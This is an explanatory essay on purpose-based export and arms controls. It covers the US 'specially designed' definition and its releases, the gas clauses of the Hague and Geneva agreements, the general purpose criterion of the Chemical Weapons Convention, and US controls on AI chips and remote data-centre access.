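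BIS illustrates this with entry 1A007, on electrical devices specially designed to set off explosives. A garage door opener could be used to set off a bomb, because it sends a coded electrical signal that makes another device act. It does not meet the test, however, because its range is short and its coding is simple. A transmitter with a longer range, advanced coding to prevent interference and signals specific to blasting caps would meet it, because those properties have a "direct and proximate causal relationship" to the function in the entry.

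The second test applies only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software ("parts", for short). Paragraph (a) catches a part if it is for use in or with a product on either department's list, even if the part adds nothing to the product's performance. Some commenters wanted BIS to judge parts by the "peculiarly responsible" standard alone. BIS replied that a crude part may be essential for repairing a sophisticated machine. It also thought the standard too subjective for parts, and wanted a rule under which ten people with the same facts would reach the same answer.

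Only the first test applies to a complete machine or a raw material, and neither can use any of the releases. The law firm Steptoe criticises the "direct and proximate" wording as highly vague, because an exporter needs detailed knowledge of rival products to judge what is special about its own. Steptoe finds the rule for parts a bit clearer. The criticism is fair, and BIS itself objected to using the standard for parts, which supports it.

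Some entries use "specially designed" to exempt items from control. BIS explains that in those cases exporters apply paragraph (a) but not paragraph (b). The releases in paragraph (b) are meant to free harmless parts from control, but applying them here would remove those parts' exemption.

### The six releases

A part falls outside the definition if it meets any one of the releases. Several releases compare the part with an ordinary product, which here means one that neither list names or one that the Commerce list controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, its lightest form of control. The State Department's version of the definition, in the eCFR's *Specially designed*, has five releases.

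| Release | What frees the part under Commerce rules | What the release depends on | State Department version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | Officials have found that it is not specially designed | A government decision | Officials have found that it belongs under Commerce rules |
| (b)(2) | It is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder | The object | The same |
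| (b)(3) | It matches a part used in an ordinary product that is or was in production | The object and its actual use | It matches a part used in any such product that the Munitions List does not name |
| (b)(4) | Its developer knew it would be for use in both listed and ordinary products | The developer's knowledge | Its developer knew it would be for use in both Munitions List items and other products |
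| (b)(5) | Its developer had no particular product or type of product in mind | The developer's knowledge | The same |
| (b)(6) | Its developer knew it would be for both anti-terrorism-only and unlisted products, or for unlisted products alone | The developer's knowledge | None |

Release (b)(1) preserves old decisions and lets a firm ask for a new one, for which the Commerce, State and Defense departments must all agree that the part does not deserve control. BIS did not want a general exemption for "insignificant" parts, because exporters would disagree about what was significant, so it left that judgement to officials case by case.

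Paragraph (b)(2) releases the types of hardware it lists from the definition "regardless of form or fit". The 2012 draft had included an open category of "basic hardware", which BIS removed because it feared exporters would interpret it too broadly. A hinge, unlike a washer, is not on the list, so even a simple hinge must qualify for release under another paragraph.

The third release applies when a part has the same function and performance as one used in an ordinary product, and the same or "equivalent" form and fit. BIS's example is a fuel pump from a civil aircraft. The pump is still equivalent if a manufacturer reshapes it solely to fit a space in a military aircraft, but not if the manufacturer also uses stronger materials so that it can pump at higher pressure. The ordinary product must have reached production, so a prototype does not count. The number of parts that go to military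 customers does not matter, nor does the original reason for developing the part. BIS took the idea from an older exemption for parts of civil aircraft and extended it to the whole list.

Releases (b)(4) to (b)(6) depend on what the developer knew. "Knowledge" has the same meaning as in the catch-all controls but can have the opposite effect, because a developer who knows that a part will also go into ordinary products can use that knowledge to release it from the definition. A part that met one of these releases during development keeps its status regardless of later sales, even if its first customer is an air force.

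Release (b)(6) exists because some entries controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons use the term "specially designed". Entry 9A990, for example, covers certain tractors and parts specially designed for them. A gasket whose maker developed it for both those tractors and unlisted pick-up trucks is released under (b)(6). The State Department has no such entries, so it does not need a sixth release.

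The two versions of (b)(3) and (b)(4) differ because each department decides only whether its own rules apply. A part shared by a stealth fighter and an older military transport plane might fall outside the Munitions List but still count as specially designed under the Commerce rules. An exporter may therefore have to apply the definition three times, for the Munitions List, for the military entries on the Commerce list, and for the rest of that list.

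### What the documents must prove

An exporter that relies on one of the last three releases must have documents dating from the part's development, and an engineer's recollection years later is not enough. The documents may include early design papers, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications or contracts. They must establish "in their totality" what the release requires. For (b)(4), they must show that the developer knew of both listed and ordinary uses, and for (b)(5), that the developer had no particular product or type of product in mind.

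An exporter without the documents cannot use these releases, even if its claims about the part are true. It must also keep the documents under the ordinary record-keeping rules. A commenter asked BIS to add military specifications to the examples of acceptable documents, but BIS declined because such specifications are only one factor in deciding which department controls an item.

### Four aircraft parts

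Suppose an American company builds a fighter, the Harrow, which is on the Munitions List. Entry 9A610.x on the Commerce list covers parts specially designed for military aircraft, unless another entry names them. Another company builds a civil jet, the Linden, which the Commerce list controls only for anti-terrorism reasons.

The Harrow's builder designs a bolt for it in an unusual alloy, and nobody else buys that bolt. Paragraph (a) catches the bolt because it is for use in the Harrow, but paragraph (b)(2) releases it. The alloy makes no difference because (b)(2) releases bolts regardless of "form", which includes the material. If no other entry covers such bolts, the firm can export most of them without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns exporters not to take this release out of context. An entry that named a type of bolt without using the words "specially designed" would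 still cover that type.

A bracket that holds a fuel line in both aircraft is for use in the Harrow, so paragraph (a) covers it too. The Linden is in production and uses the same bracket, so (b)(3) releases it, and the exporter does not need to know who designed it or why. Moving the bolt holes to suit the Harrow would not change this, but strengthening the bracket to bear the fighter's higher loads would. If both aircraft were still prototypes, (b)(3) would not apply, and the developer would need to satisfy (b)(4) with documents showing that it had meant the bracket for both.

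The next example is a small electric motor that its maker developed for a general catalogue. Paragraph (a) catches the motor because the Harrow's builder is the first customer, but (b)(5) releases it if the design papers and marketing plan show that the maker had no particular product in mind. The maker could not qualify for this release by taking care not to learn who wanted such a motor, because the definition of knowledge covers wilful avoidance.

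BIS's guidance is more permissive here than the text of the rule. It allows (b)(5) for a part developed for machine tools, medical equipment and aircraft, although the rule says a general-purpose part must be developed without a particular type of commodity in mind and gives "an aircraft or machine tool" as examples. BIS presumably means that a wide enough mix of types does not count as a particular type. A careful exporter whose records show such a mix would check whether (b)(4) also applied.

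The last part is a valve that an engineer developed only for the Harrow. Paragraph (a) catches it and no release applies, so 9A610.x covers it. Five years later, the Linden's builder starts using the same valve. Once the version of the Linden with that valve is in production, (b)(3) releases the valve from 9A610.x for every customer, including other air forces, unless another entry names it.

Paragraph (b)(3) may seem to let a single civil sale release a military part from control. BIS responds that if a part is important enough to control regardless of what its designer intended, the government is obliged to name it on a list. That response is sound as long as officials notice the part in time, but no one has to notify them for (b)(3) to apply.

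### The 600 series

The military items that moved to the Commerce Department went into a new group of list entries called the 600 series, after the "6" in each entry's number. In April 2013, BIS created ten of these entries for aircraft, gas turbine engines and related items. It planned further rules for other kinds of equipment.

Each entry has up to three kinds of paragraph. Paragraphs .a to .w name particular items. Paragraph .x covers all other parts specially designed for the equipment in the entry or for the matching category of the Munitions List. Paragraph .y names minor parts that are subject only to anti-terrorism controls, even if they were designed for a weapon. For example, a grounding strap specially designed for a military aircraft belongs in a .y paragraph because that paragraph names grounding straps, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarification to Scope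 of Certain "600 series" Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs)*.

The State Department kept one broad parts clause for aircraft with stealth features, including the B-2, F-22 and F-35. A part specially designed for one of these aircraft remains a munition, even if it is an ordinary part. If the Harrow were one of these aircraft, its valve would stay on the Munitions List until it was used in a product that was in production and not on the Munitions List.

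Some commenters complained that the 600 series did not make the Commerce list more "positive". BIS replied that it had to avoid removing controls by accident, and acknowledged that it was moving most of the Munitions List's catch-all clauses for parts to its own list. For many simple parts, the reform therefore replaced a strict control with a lighter one. Exporters also got new duties, such as filing an electronic record for every 600 series shipment outside the .y paragraphs, whatever its value. Six commenters opposed that rule, but BIS wanted to track where the parts went.

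Licence totals don't reliably show whether the reform worked, because the reform moved licensing work from the State Department to Commerce's BIS. Commerce's total could rise while the government-wide total fell. The reform also doubled the normal life of a Commerce licence to four years, so the same trade needs fewer renewals. A fair test would compare similar parts before and after the change, and count the sales that foreign manufacturers had previously avoided.

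### Complaints and corrections

One commenter told the State Department that manufacturers would have to analyse every part they made, that exporters would reach different answers about the same part, and that officials would face a flood of requests for decisions. The department acknowledged the concern but expected the long-term benefits to outweigh the burden of adjusting. It answered the complaint that exporters would now deal with two sets of rules for one aircraft by saying that many projects already involved two sets.

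The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued more convincingly that small firms would benefit, because those without an export lawyer would find a defined term easier to apply than an undefined one. Commenters had asked for decision trees, and the BIS *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* takes users through the definition one question at a time. The tool helps with the order of the questions but cannot supply a missing design file.

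Another complaint concerned missing design records. Some parts are decades old, and nobody remembers what they were for. Both departments pointed to (b)(3), which requires no design history, and BIS thought a part with a real civil purpose would probably already be in an ordinary product. That is reasonable for an old aircraft pump, but it helps less with a general-purpose part that has sold only to military customers. Without design records, such a part remains specially designed. A reseller can ask the manufacturer for the records, but the manufacturer may prefer to keep them private.

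The releases depend on whether a list "enumerates" a product, and a product that appears only in a catch-all paragraph does not count as enumerated. Here, a catch-all paragraph is a general clause about parts, not about the buyer's end use. The State Department (2014) had to correct its rule within eighteen months, clarifying in October 2014 that such a paragraph covers unspecified parts. If a paragraph names a specific part, it enumerates that part, even if it also uses the words "specially designed".

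Suppose the Munitions List named "specially designed landing hooks". An exporter might have thought the words "specially designed" made this a catch-all paragraph, and concluded that the hooks were not enumerated. A spring-loaded latch used in both the hooks and a fighter would then have seemed free from control under the State Department's version of (b)(3). After the correction, the hooks count as enumerated, so the latch's use in them does not free it from control.

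The same rule shows that numerical entries also need updating. In 2013 the department had limited its control on aircraft lithium-ion batteries to those above 28 volts, after ten commenters called the draft too broad. In 2014 it raised the limit to 38 volts because the lower figure covered batteries in normal use on commercial aircraft.

Later changes have been small. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) reorganised the department's definitions, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) puts "equivalent", "enumerated" and "catch-all control" in one section after "specially designed". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) deleted specially designed shells, liners and comfort pads from the entry on military helmets, because the .x paragraph already covered them. In August 2026 both definitions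 still had their 2013 structure, with six releases in the Commerce Department's definition and five in the State Department's.

### Where intent went

In 2011, BIS aimed to free exporters from having to determine what a designer had intended. A commenter objected that the State Department's 2012 draft still focused on the designer's intentions, and the department conceded that it had not completely eliminated this focus, though it had tried to minimize it.

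For parts, the first half of the test no longer depends on intent. The State Department deliberately confined the words "as a result of development" to the "peculiarly responsible" test. BIS applies "for use in or with" to any part that is "in any way" for use with a listed product, though the phrase might suggest a purpose. For complete machines, the development process still matters, because somebody must have given the machine the relevant properties while developing it. This is closer to the old distinctive-property reading than to a test of intent.

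Intent matters again in the last three releases, but only in the exporter's favor. In *Lachman*, evidence of the designers' intent helped convict them. Under the 2013 definition, a part for use with a listed product is controlled by default, and its exporter may offer evidence of the developer's knowledge to have it released. BIS acknowledged that many exporters would see this as "a more aggressive control stance" than before.

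A good argument for this arrangement is that it gives manufacturers a reason to keep the evidence of design in their files and show it to officials. They had little reason to keep it when it could only bring a part under control. But a firm can write the file with the release in mind, for instance by adding a paragraph about farm machinery to the marketing plan for a missile component. One such paragraph should not be enough, because the documents as a whole must establish the point and BIS replaced the draft's "reasonable expectation" of civil use with a requirement of knowledge, but an official would still have to read the whole file to find that out.

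In some cases the definition gives the same answers as the exclusive-use reading that BIS rejected. It would exempt the Alder 80's glass scale, which also works in microscopes, and control its splash cover, which fits nothing else. But it makes an exemption harder to prove. The exclusive-use reading required only that a part could work in uncontrolled equipment. Under (b)(3), somebody must have used the part in an ordinary product that reached production, and under (b)(4), the developer must have documented that use in advance.

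The control panel in *Lachman* might even satisfy (b)(4). If its makers' documents had shown that it was meant for both the small, unlisted press and a large, listed one, the text of (b)(4) would support releasing it, although the First Circuit had rejected an exclusive-use reading of "specially designed" to prevent makers from avoiding control in this way. The government would then have to name such panels on the list, or rely on a catch-all and on what the seller knew about the buyer.

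## Treaty definitions that turn on purpose

Under a catch-all control, the buyer's purpose determines whether a sale needs a licence, which the government can still grant. Some weapons treaties instead use purpose to define the weapon itself, and no government may permit a weapon that meets the definition.

### The "sole object" clause of 1899

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, in the text kept by the International Committee of the Red Cross, applied only in wars between the parties and lapsed as soon as a country outside the agreement joined the fighting.

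Only the United States voted against it, according to *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, an early account of the proceedings. The American naval delegate, Captain Mahan, objected that no such shell was yet in practical use, so nobody could know whether gas was crueller than the weapons already allowed.

A shell that scattered metal fragments as well as gas had two purposes, so on a literal reading the declaration did not cover it. The historian Simon Jones writes that Germany added an irritant to shrapnel shells in October 1914, "technically not breaking" the Hague agreement. The exclusive-use reading of "specially designed" has the same weakness, since a second function is enough to exempt an item.

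The word "projectiles" left a second gap, because it did not cover gas released by other means. At Ypres on 22 April 1915, German soldiers released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches (*Gas Warfare*, 1914-1918-online). Less than four weeks later, a member of the British parliament asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. The minister who replied conceded that the clause's terms covered only projectiles, but said it was obviously meant to stop the spreading of gas (Hansard, 1915), and he was probably right about the aim.

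After the war, German lawyers went further and claimed that even artillery gas shells were lawful, the legal historian Miloš Vec reports, because spreading gas was not the shells' only purpose. They argued that the main purpose was to render the enemy harmless. Under that argument, the declaration would have forbidden nothing, since no army spreads gas for its own sake.

Better wording would probably not have kept gas off the battlefield. Vec finds no documents that explain Germany's motive, and the legal defences came afterwards. Germany also defended its use of gas as a reprisal against France, which makes sense only if gas was otherwise illegal. A separate Hague rule banned "poison or poisoned weapons", and German writers answered that gas was not poison.

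Captain Crozier, an American delegate, had described the general problem at the 1899 conference, in a debate about expanding bullets. He argued that if the treaty banned one construction, designers would look for another that was just as cruel, such as a bullet that tumbled inside the body. He wanted the treaty to state the principle so that it would also cover later designs. The conference never voted on his amendment.

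### From use to possession

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) forbade Germany to make or import poison gas. The victors found it harder to bind themselves, because industry needed several of the same gases. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts concluded that governments could not restrict the manufacture of any particular gas. Some delegates thought laws might limit the quantities, but most considered even that unworkable, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

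The Geneva Protocol of 1925 came out of a conference on the arms trade. The Trench's *Geneva Protocol at 90* recounts how delegates unexpectedly ran into the problem of goods with both civil and military uses. The protocol dropped the terms "projectiles" and "sole object". It covered poisonous gases and all similar liquids, materials or devices, but banned only their use in war. Countries could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate.

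A ban on possession required a test to distinguish weapons from industrial stocks. Technical committees of the League of Nations developed one over the following years, and the first complete version appeared in a draft treaty for the disarmament conference that opened in 1932. Arms control specialists call this test the general purpose criterion. The conference failed, and the criterion became binding only with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

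### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, regardless of where it came from or how it was made. This very broad definition covers many pesticides and cleaning products.

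Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, all toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

There are four groups of permitted purposes:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
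- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Police may hold tear gas for riots, but Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention (University of Oslo copy) bars the use of riot control agents as a method of warfare. Whether a canister of tear gas is lawful therefore depends on its purpose, which nobody could determine by examining the canister.

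Under a catch-all control, an unlisted pump can be exported freely unless the seller learns something about the buyer that triggers the control or the government intervenes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, bans toxic chemicals unless the holder fits the exception for permitted purposes. The ban also applies to a government's own stocks, whether or not anyone intends to export them.

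For hardware, the convention uses a design clause, which covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause harm through the toxic properties of such chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions. The chemical and the munition each count as a weapon separately, so a country cannot escape the ban by storing them apart. The metal fragments in the shells of October 1914 would not exempt those shells today, because the irritant inside would be a chemical weapon by itself.

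The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar test, but it does not mention what the holder intends. Under Article I, quoted in *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), countries may never make, acquire or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as protection or preventing disease. A critic needs to show only that no peaceful reason would explain the stock. Under the chemical convention, a critic can argue either that the stock is unexplained or that the holder has a forbidden purpose for a stock that looks normal.

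### A waterworks with too much chlorine

Suppose a town's waterworks disinfects its water with chlorine, using two tonnes a month and keeping six in store. Chlorine is toxic, so the waterworks needs the exception. Disinfecting water is a peaceful purpose, and three months' supply is a reasonable amount for it. An inspector could confirm this from the delivery notes, the dosing records and the size of the town.

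Now suppose the store holds 300 tonnes. The manager gives the same explanation, and no letter or witness contradicts him, but 300 tonnes would last the town twelve and a half years. The quantity does not fit the stated purpose, so the exception does not apply, even though nobody has found out what the chlorine is really for.

The manager may have contracts showing that the site is a depot for fifty towns of the same size, in which case 300 tonnes is again three months' supply. The convention sets no maximum for such a stock because the right amount depends on the need. The type of chemical matters in the same way, so he would find it hard to explain any amount of a toxic chemical with no use in water treatment.

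This is why the words "types and quantities" are useful. In *Lachman*, prosecutors needed a signed letter and the engineers' accounts to show what a control panel was for, whereas an inspector who doubts the waterworks can measure its chlorine tank and compare the stock with the town's consumption. If the quantity is out of proportion to that use, the chlorine falls outside the convention's exception. Under the catch-all, a disproportionate order of 300 vacuum pumps for a coffee business was only a warning sign about the buyer. The convention's test works because inspectors can compare the stock with a normal rate of use, and a purpose-based rule for AI would need something similar.

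It works less well on small stocks and in large industries. If the manager has secretly promised his ordinary six tonnes to a militia, that chlorine is a chemical weapon, but the amount does not reveal this. An earlier post on Arms Control Law, the blog that published *From irritant to tear-gas* (2020), estimates that the German army released 150 to 168 tonnes of chlorine at Ypres. One waterworks could hardly hide that much, but in a country whose factories used 500,000 tonnes a year, it would be about 0.03% of consumption, which ordinary accounting errors could conceal.

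*Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that OPCW inspectors and other staff establish the facts, and that political bodies, chiefly an Executive Council of member states, judge whether those facts show that a country has broken the convention. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, finds the convention rather vague about who has the final say. Some negotiators thought each country should judge for itself.

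The council normally needs a two-thirds majority. Trapp thinks the system worked well until sarin and chlorine were used in the Syrian war, when geopolitical interests divided the governments that had to make these judgements. A measured quantity gives them less to argue about, but they can still disagree about whether the explanation for it is believable.

### What the schedules do

The convention also has an annex with three schedules of chemicals. Article II states that the schedules identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures". They determine much of what countries must declare and where inspectors routinely go. An unlisted chemical gets less routine checking, but it still counts as a weapon under the convention if someone holds it for use as one.

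The negotiators needed schedules as well as the broad ban because inspectors could not visit every farm, hospital and factory that owns something toxic. The schedules let inspectors concentrate on a manageable set of chemicals and plants, and any chemical that governments leave off is still banned as a weapon.

Article II combines the schedules with a quantity threshold and a purpose test when it defines chemical weapons production facilities, which countries must eliminate. A plant qualifies if, at any time since the start of 1946, someone designed, built or used it for the final stage of making a chemical on the first schedule. The same applies to any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use in that country above one tonne a year.

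Plants able to make less than one tonne, such as small laboratories, are exempt. Plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product that makes up no more than 3% of output are also exempt if they are subject to declaration and inspection. Because the definition refers to permitted use, it covers a factory built for a chemical that nobody has listed yet.

### Unlisted chemicals and uneven laws

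The ban covers many more chemicals than routine inspections do. Chlorine is on none of the three schedules, so the waterworks with 300 tonnes of it would not be routinely inspected for it. Another country could request a challenge inspection, a special visit to a suspected site, which the Executive Council can block only by a three-quarters majority. But that country would have to suspect the waterworks first. A government that relies on the schedules to find cheating may therefore miss a weapon made from an ordinary industrial chemical.

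The criterion also depends on national law, because the convention binds governments, and each must pass its own rules for companies and individuals. *National Implementation Measures*, guidance from VERTIC, which helps countries draft such laws, recommends a general criminal ban on chemical weapons as well as penalties for certain dealings in scheduled chemicals. If a country's law punished only those dealings, prosecutors might be unable to use it against a group making an unlisted chemical. India's statute, as published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, repeats the criterion almost word for word.

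Many countries were slow to pass these laws. Spence (2005) reports in *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation* that the convention's first review conference called for an action plan on the subject in 2003, six years after the convention took effect. The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* is still meant partly to help countries find gaps. Both are evidence that implementation has been uneven, but they do not establish how many countries have left out the criterion itself.

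Relying on the schedules alone would be worse, because a chemist could avoid the ban by inventing a compound, which would stay lawful until governments agreed to list it. The criterion bans the compound as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon. The experts in Washington in 1922 had seen no hope of restricting research that might discover new gases. The criterion does not require anyone to predict what researchers will find, and it leaves them free to study toxic chemicals for permitted purposes.

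The same reasoning covers old chemicals that are too useful to ban. One post on Arms Control Law calls it a painful paradox that the destruction of the most toxic agents led to the return of chlorine, a common industrial chemical, as a weapon in Syria. The purpose criterion did not prevent those attacks, but it made the chlorine a chemical weapon once someone meant to attack people with it. Whoever used it had much less room to argue that the wording did not apply than the German lawyers of the 1920s had.

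## Numbers, design and end use in AI chip controls

American controls on AI chips began with numerical thresholds, like those for milling machines. BIS has since added a clause on what a chip is "designed or marketed" for, letters to individual chip makers, and end-use controls on data centres. The same general-purpose chip can train a shopping assistant or help to design a warhead, so regulators cannot distinguish the two customers by measuring the chip.

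### Total processing performance

BIS measures AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which counts multiply-accumulate operations. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of these operations.

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The formula doubles the rate because each operation includes a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by the bit length largely cancels that advantage.

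Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. It performs half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The rate comes from the manufacturer's performance claims, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, so anyone with the data sheet can calculate the TPP.

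### Chips built to fit the limits

BIS first listed AI chips in October 2022, in entry 3A090. The entry covered chips that had both a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and a data transfer rate with other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Transfer speed matters because many chips have to share their results while they train a large model. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

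Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It followed this with the H800, an H100 with slower links. Nvidia could legally sell both without a licence. Like the imaginary Alder 100 milling machine, the chips fell just short of a threshold, but Nvidia had designed them to do so.

BIS (2023) revised the entry in a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. The new entry has no threshold for data exchange, so a TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself for a chip to be controlled. It also covers slower chips if their performance density is high. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the area made with advanced transistors. Without the density test, a maker could have avoided the controls by dividing one powerful chip into several weaker ones for the customer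 to wire together.

The strictest part of the entry, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second part, 3A090.b, covers chips with a density below 5.92 if they have either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

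Many gaming chips would reach these limits, because rendering video games and training models use similar arithmetic. The entry therefore exempts chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Density (approximate) | Market | Result under the 2023 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Data centres | Controlled |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,285 | 8.7 | Gaming | Controlled, because its TPP is above 4,800 |
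| RTX 4090 D | about 4,700 | 7.7 | Gaming | Exempt, because it is not for data centres |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Data centres | Below every limit |

The H100 is controlled regardless of what Nvidia designed it for. The RTX 4090 is a gaming chip, but it is too fast for the exemption that covers chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia then made the RTX 4090 D, a version for China that is about a tenth slower and qualifies for the exemption. If Nvidia sold it for data centres, its performance density would put it in 3A090.a.

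This clause is safer than the releases in the 2013 definition of "specially designed", since a maker cannot use its own documents to exempt a chip above the limit. The word "marketed" also makes the clause easier to check, because an official can read Nvidia's brochures without seeing its design files. Nvidia could not avoid the control by removing "data centre" from the brochures if the design files showed that purpose. But because the clause concerns the maker's plans, it does not stop a buyer from filling a data centre with gaming cards.

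BIS also lets exporters ship some chips for uses outside data centres under licence exceptions, which are standing permissions. For China, the exporter must notify BIS and wait 25 days, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024).

Foundries make chips to other companies' designs, and the design clause is harder for them to apply. A foundry can examine the design it receives, but it may not know how its customer will market the chip. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and for the firms that package and test chips. Under these rules, BIS presumes that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a and are designed or marketed for data centres, unless the foundry can show otherwise.

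The November 2026 rule left foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Foundries also need a licence to transfer certain chips anywhere in the world unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Designers based in Israel cannot become "authorised", so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved (*Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). A clause about the chip's design therefore now depends partly on the designer's nationality, which is easier to establish than the designer's intentions.

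### Letters to the chip makers

Is-informed letters need not be public, but Nvidia and AMD, which are publicly traded, disclosed theirs. Nvidia reported in a securities filing that the government had told it on 26 August 2022, six weeks before the first chip entry, that it needed a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. The government cited the risk that the chips might go to a military end use or end user. Nvidia warned that the requirement could affect about $400 million of sales that quarter. AMD received a similar notice covering its MI250 chip.

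The letter to Nvidia had to set its own threshold because there was no control list entry to refer to. It covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and data exchange. In October, BIS applied much the same limits to every exporter.

The letters of April 2025 covered chips that the thresholds had missed. Nvidia had built the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits, and its TPP of 2,368 was just below one of them, 2,400. On 9 April 2025, according to another Nvidia filing, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China and other listed countries, or to companies based there. The stated risk this time was that the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments, and AMD expected up to $800 million for its MI308.

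The letter also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read data from its memory), its interconnect bandwidth (how fast chips can exchange data), or both. The 2023 entry uses neither measure. Memory bandwidth matters because a chip running a trained model often spends more time reading data than calculating. The H20 was slow at arithmetic by Nvidia's standards but had faster memory than the original H100, so its TPP did not show how useful it was.

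The letters let BIS respond to particular chips without rewriting the entry, but they did not bind a third company with a similar chip.

A licence requirement is also easier to relax than a ban. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and equivalent chips to China and Macau, subject to conditions. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 4,800 limit. BIS changed the policy without changing the list entry, so one cannot tell from a control-list threshold whether the government will approve a sale.

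### The policy statement of May 2025

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among importers of American AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. The customers sent data and instructions over the internet and received results, while the chips stayed in the data centres.

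BIS responded on 13 May 2025 with a reading of its existing catch-alls. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) identifies activities that may need a licence when someone knows that an AI model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence:

- sending advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train a model for a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo
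- changing the use or user of chips that are already abroad, so that they train such a model
- support by a U.S. person for such training, even if that person supplies no chips

BIS added that it might put foreign companies that trained such models on the Entity List even if they had broken no American rule.

The statement covered only training, and a chip supplier would have to know how a model would be used before the model existed. A buyer of vacuum pumps usually knows what the pumps are for, but a developer may train a general-purpose language model before finding customers for it, and the same model can write advertisements or sort intercepted messages.

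BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the same day, gives exporters more practical checks. It lists 11 red flags, including a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough electricity and cooling for the chips, and a cloud provider that cannot confirm its users are based outside China. It recommends extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more, since they could offer enough chips to train models for companies of concern. The 10-megawatt figure has no legal effect by itself, but sellers can use it as a starting point for their checks.

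### The rule of November 2026

BIS took a different approach in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before public comment. It came into force on 19 November 2026. According to BIS's accompanying announcement (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as an executive order requires, so its "SI models" are ordinary AI models.

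Its main addition is section 744.24 of the EAR. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for companies based in listed countries. Aggregate TPP is the chips' combined TPP. The listed countries are Macau and those under American arms embargoes, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of them.

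The exporter needs to know who will use the data centre and how much computing power they will get, but no longer has to know what a model is for. BIS justifies this by arguing that computing power on this scale can train and run models that could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The control therefore covers many civilian projects, and BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

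Section 744.24 covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. No licence exceptions apply. A foreign server maker that knows of the forbidden use also cannot rely on the EAR's *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts foreign products containing only a small share of American parts.

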